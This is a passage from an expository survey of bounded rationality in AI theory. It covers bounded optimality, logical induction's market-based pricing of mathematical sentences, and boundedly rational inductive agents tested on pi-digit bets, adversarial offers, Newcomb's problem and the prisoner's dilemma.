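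Russell and Subramanian's definition has therefore held up much better than their methods. They claimed that bounded optimality is desirable, that designers can provably achieve it, and that AI as a whole can be seen as the study of it. They proved the second claim for very simple agents. They said themselves that the third might not stand the test of time, and some safety theorists object that a theory of this kind offers guidance only to the designer.

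### Later work on limited programs

Russell reviewed the idea in 1997 and again in 2016. In *Defining Intelligence* he went further than the 1995 paper, arguing that "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". In his view, one can only ask how to configure such a system so that it does best on average. He also noted that many researchers now interpret apparent human irrationality as the result of a good program running on limited hardware.

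Much of the technical work since 1995 has concerned the part of a program that chooses computations. Hay's thesis *Principles of Metalevel Control*, which Russell supervised, developed the theory of metalevel decision processes further. Focusing on the choice of computations makes the problem more manageable, but a metalevel policy is the best only for a given set of computations, and the theory does not count the time the agent takes to apply the policy.

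Hutter limited programs differently, by bounding the length and running time of the policies that a version of AIXI considers. That agent searches through the permitted policies while it runs, so its time per step grows exponentially with the maximum policy length. Bounded optimality is stricter, because the limit applies to the whole agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) draws on both approaches. It counts everything an agent does as work, including reading observations, selecting computations and updating beliefs. It measures how hard a task is for a particular system by the length of the shortest extra input that would let the system reach a required standard within a fixed amount of work.

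### The Bellman equation and the best action

The idea that a bounded agent can have a best program but no best action came up again on LessWrong in 2025. Christopher King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, distinguished between following the policy with the highest expected utility and always choosing the action with the highest expected utility. For an agent with unlimited computing power, the two are the same because of an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

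V(*s*) = max over *a* of [R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′)]

The value of a situation is the immediate reward for the best action plus the expected value of the next situation. An agent that takes the best action in every situation therefore follows the best policy. King argued that this fails for an agent with limited computing power. There may be no policy it can run that always finds the best action, and which action is best may depend on how much computing it has already done, so rationality applies only to whole policies rather than to single actions.

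King's example uses SHA-3, a function that scrambles data so that nobody can feasibly recover the original. An agent sees the scrambled version of a random 512-bit string and has to guess how many times the digit *e* appears in the original, written in base 16. In King's case the answer is ten. But a program can store the answers for only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so the best program almost certainly gives the same guess every time and gets this one wrong. King put that guess at 32, but it should be eight, because 512 bits make 128 digits in base 16 and on average one in 16 is an *e*. A reader objected that several strings may have the same scrambled version, so the original is not well defined. King accepted this and suggested a random one-to-one function instead, which repairs the example.

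King was right that the best program for a given machine may choose badly in a particular case, because correcting that choice might take memory or time that the program uses better elsewhere. Russell and Subramanian had based their definition of bounded optimality on the same idea 30 years earlier. King's title is too strong, however, since versions of Bellman's principle hold for some limited agents.

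*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) studies policies that are the best within a restricted class. It asks when such a policy remains the best for the rest of the task after each step, which is essentially Bellman's principle. In the paper's model, the aim is to succeed at least once, so the agent plans as though it has not succeeded yet. The paper proves that the principle holds if the class is closed under splicing. Roughly, this means that if you take a policy from the class and replace what it does after a certain history with what another member would do, the result is still in the class. The principle can fail for other classes, and the paper's counterexample involves limited memory.

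Limited memory can cause the failure, as the example of a forgetful driver shows. He lives at the second exit of a motorway, but the exits look alike and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Always leaving at an exit takes him off too early, and never leaving takes him past his home. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. After he passes the first exit, the best policy for the rest of the journey is to leave at the next one, but he still tosses a coin. Splicing the two policies together, so that he tosses a coin at the first exit and always leaves at the second, would get him home half the time, but he would have to remember passing an exit. McGregor and colleagues used a version of this puzzle to show that a random policy can be the only best one in a limited class. When all policies are allowed, a uniquely best policy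 is never random.

In Russell and Subramanian's lists of rules, any rules can follow the ones that have already run, so splicing two lists together in effect always gives another allowed list. This is why dynamic programming, which relies on Bellman's principle, finds the best list. Programs that must fit into eight megabytes lack this property, because splicing two of them together may produce one that is too big.

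Another way to keep an equation like Bellman's is to include a penalty for computation in the utility. Hay and colleagues did this by treating each computation as a step in a Markov decision process with a penalty of *c*. In *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, Ortega and Braun derived a wider family of equations that includes Bellman's, for agents that weigh gains in utility against the information processing required. But solving such equations also takes computation, which neither theory's penalty covers. A designer can solve them in advance and build the answer into a program, but an agent that solved them during the task might lose more time than it saved.

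## Logical induction and beliefs about unfinished computations

A designer looking for the best program for a machine can judge programs by their results alone, but an agent that chooses its own computations needs beliefs about their results before it runs them. Russell and Wefald represented these beliefs as probabilities. However, the result of a computation follows logically from facts the agent already has, and the axioms of probability require an agent that is certain of those facts to be certain of the result too.

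### Why the axioms ask too much

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues pointed out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a reasoner who obeys the axioms of probability must be at least as sure of the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2. A computer can easily find that digit, but Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel proved in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that no program can calculate a function that obeys the axioms and gives probability 1 to every theorem of standard arithmetic. If a program could calculate one, it could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. This would produce a complete and consistent set of arithmetical claims, which Gödel's work shows no program can do. A program can at best produce guesses that approach the right probability,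 and nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

The obvious remedy of starting with probabilities that ignore most logical connections, then updating them by Bayes' rule whenever a proof turns up, may produce beliefs that never settle. Suppose a reasoner gives A, X and Y a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. Someone then proves that X implies A. This rules out the case in which X is true and A is false, which had a probability of 1/4, so the probability of A rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. A second proof shows that A implies Y. This rules out the case in which A is true and Y is false, which now has a probability of 1/3, so the probability of A falls back to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

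Further proofs about new sentences can repeat this cycle for ever. These proofs need not contain any information about A, since X may be "A and Z" and Y may be "A or Z", each written in a form that the reasoner does not recognise. Demski showed that someone who chooses which proofs to reveal can manipulate a wide range of reasoners in this way. In 2018 Demski described a starting distribution, found by Sam Eisenstat, with which a reasoner avoids the problem by also treating the choice of what to reveal as evidence.

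### Earlier accounts of limited reasoners

Good recognized in 1950 that only a logically omniscient reasoner could obey the axioms of probability, and he proposed a weaker requirement for everyone else. He later described dynamic probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player who looks one move further ahead may lower her estimated chance of winning from 60% to 40%, although the board has not changed. This describes what limited reasoners do, but it does not determine which dynamic probabilities are reasonable.

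In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the problem with the example of a bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

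In the next article in the same issue, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the theory. For Hacking, a statement is possible for a person until she knows that it is false, and she may know both A and "A implies B" without having concluded B. Her probabilities only have to fit what she has worked out so far. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman made a related proposal, which applies the axioms only within a limited set of sentences that the reasoner is considering.

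These proposals place realistic demands on a reasoner but give her little guidance. Garrabrant and colleagues objected that relaxing the axioms until someone finds a proof does not settle what the probability should be before then. A bettor who has not computed the digit can satisfy Hacking's requirement with a probability of 10% or 90%.

Russell and Wefald knew that their theory had this gap. Critch and Krueger (2020) quote their admissions in a historical note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical work that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Russell and Wefald wrote that they treated computations as random experiments even when the results were completely determined, and that Good's dynamic probabilities "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". They left revising the axioms as an open philosophical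 problem and said that their formulas were justified only heuristically, with support from practical results.

Critch and Krueger complain that many later theories, such as Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's from 2011, still have agents model unfinished computations with ordinary probability. The complaint matters most when computations are logically connected. If a single computation will show that an action is worth either 0.8 or 0.2, an agent can safely give each result a probability of one half, because none of its other beliefs depend on the answer. But if a thousand computations constrain one another in ways the agent has not noticed, treating them as separate coin tosses may lead it to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose overall. A theory of how the effort of thinking changes a game can perhaps take the probabilities as given, but a theory of what to believe has to explain where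 they come from.

### A market in sentences

The usual argument for the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a bettor by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so the argument requires the bettor to know every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI kept the argument but put limits on the bookmaker.

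In the logical induction model, a reasoner posts a price every day for a share in each sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A separate process publishes theorems. On day *n*, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The time it takes may grow only polynomially with *n*. To measure a trader's wealth on day *n*, take every assignment *W* of true and false to the sentences that the published theorems do not rule out, and calculate

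*W*(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ)

which is the total value in *W* of all its trades so far, including the cash it has paid and received. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked less than $50 by then. After that, it gains 50 cents every day without risk, so it exploits the market.

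A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and the prices are 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining truth assignment, so the trader doesn't have to judge which sentence is true.

### How the algorithm sets prices

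Garrabrant and colleagues proved the non-obvious result that some computable prices can withstand every polynomial-time trader. They did so by describing an algorithm that calculates such prices.

On day *n*, the algorithm takes the first *n* traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. It makes several versions of each, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each version's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget. It then combines the versions into one trader, giving the version of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*).

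Next, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader's trades that day will gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. If there is only one sentence, and the trader buys 0.6 − *p* shares at a price of *p*, then it buys below 60 cents and sells above. At 60 cents it makes no trade, so it gains nothing. If the trader would instead buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where a buyer cannot gain. With many sentences, the price of one may affect trades in another, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that suitable prices exist.

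The combined trader gains less than $1 in total over all days. If any single trader could exploit the market, one of its versions with a limited budget could too. The combined trader would then also gain without limit, because all the other versions together can lose at most $2. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

Brouwer's theorem requires trades to change continuously with prices, so a trader may not switch abruptly from buying to selling. This restriction also protects the market from paradoxes such as the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence is true and worth $1, while at 60 cents it is false and worthless. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance the market. A trader that must shift gradually from buying to selling does neither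 at some price in between, and the market can settle there. An embedded agent needs this protection because its own beliefs are part of the world it reasons about.

### Ten cents for a digit of pi

Logical induction gives a reason to value the ticket on a remote digit of pi at ten cents. The argument uses a sequence of sentences of the form "digit *k* of pi is a 7." The positions *k* grow so fast that a program can write down the *n*th sentence by day *n* but cannot compute the digit until long afterwards.

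If the price of each new sentence stays at 15 cents, a trader that sells a share of each gains five cents a share on average, because it eventually pays out $1 on a tenth of them. If the price stays at seven cents, a buyer gains three cents a share on average. To limit its losses, the trader has to wait for earlier bets to be decided before making many more, but it has unlimited time. The price must therefore approach ten cents.

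If a quick test could pick out digits that are 7s in 15% of cases, a trader could buy those shares at ten cents and gain an average of five cents on each. Their price would then have to rise to 15 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore defined a sequence as pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the long-run proportion of true sentences is *p* in every infinite selection that a polynomial-time method can make, even one that uses the market prices. They proved that a logical inductor's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* then approaches *p*. They assumed that the digits of pi meet this condition, but did not prove it.

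The long-run proportion does not always exist. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own remote digit, which makes all its sentences true if even and false if odd. The sensible price for each new sentence is 50 cents. After a true block of a billion sentences, about nine-tenths or more of all the sentences priced at 50 cents have been true, and after a false block of ten billion, most have been false. A reasoner who charges 50 cents therefore looks badly calibrated almost all the time, although nobody could have done better. A stronger version of the theorem covers such cases by considering only methods that space out their selections, so that earlier answers are known before many new bets are made.

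These theorems justify ten cents as a long-run policy, but they do not determine the price of any one ticket. If someone sets all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it remains a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from one bad day. A reasoner that pays 90 cents for the ticket on the quintillionth digit can therefore still meet the criterion. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives a reason to expect this. The best answer to a single question is the truth, and a program can have that answer built in, so only performance on a whole class of questions can distinguish good methods from lucky ones.

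### Other guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other properties from the same criterion, often by describing a trader that would exploit the market if the property failed.

| Property | What it means | How a trader would profit from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence eventually settles. | Buy whenever the price is low and sell whenever it is high. |
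| Coherence in the limit | The final prices obey the axioms of probability, and every theorem has a final price of $1. | Keep buying a published theorem for less than $1. |
| Provability induction | If a fast program lists theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1. | Buy a cheap theorem from the list, wait for its proof, and repeat. |
| Exclusive alternatives | If exactly one of several sentences must be true, their prices come to add up to about $1. | Buy one of each if the total is too low, or sell one of each if it is too high. |
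| Non-dogmatism | A sentence that has no disproof keeps a final price above zero. | Buy one share at 50 cents, one at 25 cents, one at 12.5 cents, and so on. |

Because of the first property, a logical inductor cannot behave like the reasoner whose belief in A kept moving between 1/2 and 2/3. If it did, a trader could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and gain about 17 cents in every cycle.

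By provability induction, a logical inductor can price provable claims near $1 before their proofs are found. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to check each case is to run the program, which takes one day for the first case, ten for the second, 100 for the third and a billion for the tenth. But the claim for each case can be written down quickly, and traders who bet on the pattern keep winning. For every large enough *n*, a logical inductor prices the claim for case *n* close to $1 by day *n*. It may still be unable to predict which of the three numbers the program will print, but its prices for the three will add up to about $1.

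General statements are harder. Gödel considered the claim that, for every *n*, at least one digit of pi between the *n*th and the *n*²th is not zero. He thought its probability approaches 1 as people check more cases. The philosopher George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate this probability, and how many cases would bring it above 0.999. Logical induction does not support Gödel's view in general. If the claim is true but has no proof, its final price is below $1 however many cases the theorem-prover confirms. Will Sawin and Demski had shown in 2013 that no computable method can simultaneously become certain of every true claim of this kind as it sees all the cases, meet a weak form of consistency, and avoid certainty about claims that have no proof or disproof.

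### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They did not give a definite running time for the algorithm, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. If the combined trader deals in just 20 sentences and prices are in whole cents, the search for prices alone could involve about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists. The algorithm may have to test each list against about a million assignments of true and false.

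There is also no general way to calculate how many days a logical inductor needs. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. The program could then be used to find out whether any given sentence is a theorem. If the sentence has a proof, a search through all possible proofs would eventually find it. If it has none, its price would eventually stay below some level under $1, and so would fail to stay above that level after the day the program gave. No program can decide whether every sentence is a theorem, so no program can calculate these days for any logical inductor.

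Mercier and colleagues ended their 2026 paper by looking for a computable function that learns logical facts instead of knowing them all from the start. Logical induction fits this description, though they do not cite it. A program can calculate a logical inductor's prices for any day, but the prices obey the axioms of probability only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that a program can only approach, and their objection also applies to these limiting prices, since there is no general way to tell how close a given day's price is to its final value.

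The same construction also works with traders that run in linear time, which would in principle take less computation, although the resulting market would lack some of the guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested taking a small collection of such traders in a limited domain and finding approximate prices by gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning. They left testing this to others. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the 2016 criterion with its polynomial-time traders as "one answer" to logical uncertainty.

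### Other ways to estimate

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different standard in 2016. The designer specifies how likely each question is to come up and compares polynomial-time programs by their average squared error. A program is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if no other polynomial-time program does better by more than a negligible amount as the questions get larger.

For remote digits of pi, if a tenth of them are 7s and no quick method predicts which, a program that always answers 0.1 has an average squared error of

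(0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.09

A program that always answers 0.2 scores 0.10, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Averaging matters because, as MacFie points out, if designers judged programs by their worst case, any program that couldn't solve the problem exactly would do best by answering 0.5 to every question.

Kosoy and Appel's standard resembles bounded optimality but applies to beliefs instead of actions. Both require someone to specify a distribution of problems. A logical inductor needs no such distribution, but its algorithm is far slower than the traders it must prevent from exploiting it. Logical inductors also cover more questions than MacFie's version of the scoring approach, which excludes statements that have neither a proof nor a disproof because a bet on one would never pay out.

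Newer work on heuristic estimators looks for ways to reason from the structure of a question. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are not. For example, about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.5% of the time. But *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 1%. A similar argument about multiples of three lowers it to about 0.8%. The 2024 paper calls this reasoning deductive and contrasts it with logical induction, which gives more weight to methods that have done well so far.

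### What to believe and what to compute

Garrabrant and colleagues noted that their algorithm, besides converging slowly and wasting resources, does not "think about what to think about". A user who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, cannot direct the algorithm to focus on it. Metareasoning provides this kind of direction, but it needs probabilities that Russell and Wefald could justify only by showing that they worked in practice.

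The bet on pi shows how the two theories could fit together. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 costs five cents. An agent that assigns a 10% probability to a 7 expects to gain five cents by buying the ticket. If the agent computes the digit first, it has a one in ten chance of finding a 7 and gaining 95 cents, and otherwise it keeps its money. Its average gain is 9.5 cents, so the computation is worth running only if it costs less than 4.5 cents. Logical induction supplies the 10% probability, which metareasoning uses to calculate the 4.5 cents. An agent that started with a probability of 50% would value the same computation at 2.5 cents.

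Logical induction also supports the assumption in Russell and Wefald's examples that an agent's present estimate is the average of the estimates it might have after a computation. Otherwise, an agent could expect to raise its opinion of an action merely by thinking about it, and would have reason to change its opinion at once. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to satisfy a version of this condition. In the long run, the price it expects a sentence to have on a later day matches today's price.

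Metareasoning could direct the search for proofs. A logical inductor exists for any computable order of theorems, so a controller could look first for the proofs that matter most to a decision. If every theorem still appeared eventually, the new order would change only how soon particular prices became accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues described, purely as speculation, an algorithm that uses a partly trained logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be relevant, and that sometimes trains the inductor further, when it estimates that to be the best use of its computing power.

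Such a controller would need an estimate of how much an extra hour of computing is likely to improve a belief. Critch and Krueger note that logical induction provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for different tasks. Nobody can calculate the expected improvement for all sentences, so designers would have to measure it for particular kinds of problem, as Horvitz and his colleagues did for the ventilator program. Even then, the guarantees of logical induction apply in the long run, and a doctor with a patient waiting has to act on the program's current probability.

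## Bounded inductive rationality and learning to choose

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not act on them. A simple way to turn one into an agent is to have it estimate the reward for each option and take the option with the highest estimate. This can fail because a bet on an option's reward is settled only if the agent takes that option. An agent that starts with too low an estimate for a good option may therefore avoid it forever. Garrabrant described this obstacle in 2017.

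*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of beliefs. Its boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) keeps testing efficiently computable strategies and follows those that achieve the rewards they predict.

### Promises and tests

The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees a finite set of options, chooses one and estimates its reward, then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. The agent tries to do well only in the current round, ignoring any effect its choice has on later ones.

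A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The designer decides which hypotheses to include, such as all three-layer neural networks or all eight-megabyte programs. In most of the theorems, the hypotheses are all the programs that run within a time limit that grows with the number of rounds.

The first requirement on a BRIA is that it does not overestimate on average. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ is its reward, then as the number of rounds *T* grows, the average

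(1/*T*) Σ (*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

must fall to zero or below. The second requirement applies to any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must keep testing such a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. If *h*ₜ is the promise, the hypothesis's record is

Σ (*r*ₜ − *h*ₜ), added up over the tests

and the agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

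Neither requirement constrains the agent much on its own. An agent could avoid overestimating by always giving an estimate of zero, but it would violate the second requirement if any hypothesis reliably predicted even a small reward. Raising its estimates without earning more would violate the first. The agent can satisfy both only by earning about as much as its reliable hypotheses predict.

Hypotheses promise rewards so that the agent can test them fairly. Suppose the agent chooses between two numbers and receives the one it picks as its reward. In poor rounds it can choose 0.3 or 0.4, and in rich rounds 0.6 or 0.9. One strategy always takes the larger number, and another takes the smaller number in rich rounds. If the agent tests the first strategy only in poor rounds and the second only in rich ones, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse strategy looks better. A hypothesis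 that recommends the larger number and promises exactly that number earns what it promised whenever the agent tests it, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

### A digit of pi against a sure payment

Suppose an agent can choose between a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi and a sure payment of 0.6. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues asked only that an agent learn to choose well over many rounds, and did not try to justify its choice on a single bet. They held that no theory could tell people how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture. In their version, each round *t* offers a choice between a payment equal to the 2*ᵗ*th binary digit of pi and a sure payment, which might alternate between 0.3 and 0.6.

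One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its promises are always accurate, so in the end the agent's estimates must be at least 0.3 and 0.6. An agent that always took the sure payment would meet this condition and earn 0.45 on average.

A second hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests pay 0.5 on average, so its record improves without limit and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49, even when the sure payment is 0.3. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the estimate up to 0.5. The estimates then average at least 0.55, and since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much. To do so, it must, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, choose the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6.

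The theorem behind this example assumes that the digits are unpredictable to the agent itself as well as to its hypotheses. The agent decides when to run tests, so if it could recognise the zeros, it could test the second hypothesis only on those digits and give it a very poor record.

### An offer that depends on the choice

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic program chooses between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if that program, run on this same problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise.

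A logically omniscient agent knows what its own program will choose. If it will choose the first option, it knows that the second is worth 1, so an agent that always takes the better option would choose the second instead. If it will choose the second, it knows that the second is worth nothing, so it would choose the first instead. Either choice leads to a contradiction, so no deterministic agent can know all the logical facts and always take the best option in this problem.

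A BRIA that faces the offer repeatedly learns to take the 1/2. One hypothesis recommends the first option with a promised reward of 1/2, and the option always yields that amount, so the agent's estimate cannot stay below 1/2. The agent must then earn 1/2 on average. Since the second option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the first in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

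Another hypothesis might recommend the second option and promise 1. Every time the agent tests this hypothesis, it receives 0. The second option would have paid 1 in every round in which the agent took the first, but the two requirements count only rewards that the agent receives. A BRIA therefore never has to work out what the other option would have paid, which is the step that trapped the omniscient agent.

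### The auction inside the agent

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that BRIAs exist by describing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty and receives a small allowance every round. The hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

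Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, so that it can always save enough to win another test. The total allowance for all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must approach zero. For example, the *i*th hypothesis on the list could receive 1/(*n* × *i*²) in every round *n* greater than *i*.

Suppose an agent facing the adversarial offer has two hypotheses. The first on its list recommends the sure option and promises 1/2. Once it has saved that much, it can bid 0.5 forever, because it pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back whenever it wins. The second recommends the other option and promises 1. It wins only when it has saved more than 0.5, and then it loses all its savings. With the allowance above, it must wait until the round count is about 7.4 times what it was at its last win before it wins again. If it wins in round 1,000, its next two wins come at about rounds 7,400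 and 54,600.

No account can go below zero, so the hypotheses together cannot lose more than their total allowance. The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed that allowance either. After a million rounds, the total overestimate is at most about 24, or 0.000024 per round.

The agent also runs fairly fast. At any time, it has to run only the finitely many hypotheses that have received an allowance. If the hypotheses take time of order *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the agent takes time of order *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*), where *q* must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Finding the highest bid takes far less time than a logical inductor's search for prices.

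The agent cannot avoid computing slightly more than its hypotheses do. If it ran within their time limit, one of them could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option from the one the agent was about to take, and promise 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option. But the hypothesis would promise more than the agent's estimate whenever that estimate was below 1, so the agent would break the second requirement. (The proof assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds.)

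Learning can still be extremely slow. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably earns 0.4, and the tenth would reliably earn 0.5. The tenth cannot win until it has saved 0.4, which takes more than 10¹⁸ rounds with the allowance above. An allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*²) also meets the conditions and cuts the wait to about 540 rounds, but it raises the limit on the average overestimate after a million rounds to about 0.003. If the list contains all programs in order of length, however, a 100-bit program is at about the 10³⁰th place, and even with the larger allowance it would wait more than 10¹¹⁸ rounds.

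A designer could instead start with a short list of promising strategies. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a similar market among agents made from language models, which bid from limited wealth for the right to act. Agents that bid more than they earn go bankrupt and are replaced by new ones, whereas a BRIA never stops giving each hypothesis new chances. Each winner is also paid by the agent that acts next, so an agent can profit from an early step in a long task. BRIAs have no such mechanism because they consider only the present round.

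### Guaranteed payoffs and games

The argument for taking the sure 1/2 applies more generally. Suppose that in every round a fast program can pick out an option that pays at least *L*ₜ if the agent takes it. A BRIA's long-run average reward is then at least the average of *L*ₜ, because some hypothesis recommends that option with a promised reward of *L*ₜ, and the option always pays at least that much. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that is free to walk away. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a similar result for lotteries. If a fast program can calculate their expected payoffs, a BRIA eventually does at least as well as it would by always taking the best lottery.

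In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Many philosophers recommend taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses. If the predictor is always right, a BRIA that faces the problem repeatedly learns to take only the closed box, because that choice reliably pays $1 million.

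Two BRIAs can also play against each other, for example in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 1 and the other gets nothing. A player who always betrays therefore gets at least 0.2. The paper's folk theorem shows that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than 0.2 on average. It also shows that neither will average less than 0.2 in the long run.

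To see how the players could cooperate, suppose both always estimate their reward at 0.5 and both cooperate in 90% of rounds. Each receives at least 0.54 on average, so neither overestimates. A hypothesis that recommends betrayal and promises 1 would be right in the rounds where both cooperate. But each player tests it only in some of the remaining rounds, when the other player is also betraying. Every test yields 0.2 instead of the promised 1, so the hypothesis gets a bad record and the player may reject it.

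Neyman's simple programs cooperate because they cannot count to the last round of a repeated game. The theorem's players do not look ahead at all, but they must coordinate when they run their tests. The theorem shows that the two requirements allow cooperation, but not that two auction-based agents would reach it. The requirements also allow a pair that cooperates in 10% of rounds, betrays in the rest and earns 0.24 each. The construction also relies on tests as unfair as those of the agent that tries the digits of pi only on zeros. Promises correct for unfair tests only when a hypothesis can distinguish good rounds from bad ones.

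### A learner or an optimum

Oesterheld and colleagues compared their theory with bounded optimality, which also judges an agent against a set of limited programs. Russell and Subramanian asked for the best program in the set and left the designer to find it, while a BRIA has to learn which programs to trust. According to the paper, each approach has a drawback. Designers can build a BRIA for any set of programs that a computer can list, but it behaves well only in the limit. A bounded-optimal program performs as well as its machine allows from the start, but is generally hard to find.

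The difference shows in the earlier example, where the designer misjudged the deadline and so chose the medium rule over the slow one. If a BRIA's hypotheses recommend the slow rule and promise amounts just below its true value of 0.455, the agent will eventually earn at least the promised amounts on average. Before that, it may do worse than the misinformed designer's program, and the two requirements set no limit on how long this lasts.

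The theories also treat time differently. Bounded optimality assumes a fixed machine and an environment that keeps changing while the program runs. In BRIA theory, the time limit only determines which programs count as hypotheses, and the reward does not depend on how long the agent takes to choose. If the hypotheses are all the programs within such a limit, the agent also needs more and more time per round, so no fixed machine could keep running it indefinitely with a fixed time limit per round. A set of eight-megabyte programs is finite and avoids this problem, but the auction would need a separate account for each one.

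### Whether a rational agent should minimise regret

In machine learning, BRIA theory most closely resembles a version of the bandit problem in which the learner can consult a set of experts. Researchers usually judge the learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have gained by following the best expert. They require the average regret per round to fall to zero.

No deterministic agent can avoid regret in the adversarial offer. If it takes the sure 1/2, the other option would have paid 1. If it takes the other option, it gets nothing and could have had 1/2. Its regret is therefore 1/2 in every round, even when it takes the sure option, which is the best it can do.

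Choosing at random can remove the regret. Suppose the second option's payoff depends on a separate run of the agent's program, with its own random numbers. If the agent chooses each option half the time, both are worth 0.5 on average, so it earns 0.5 and has no regret. But it would earn more, 0.5625, by taking the first option three-quarters of the time, even though its regret would then be 0.1875.

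Oesterheld and colleagues built a more striking case from Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes the first option with probability *p*, the first option's reward is 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second option's reward is *p*/4 higher.

| Probability of taking the first option | Value of the first option | Value of the second option | Average reward | Regret | Shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
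| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

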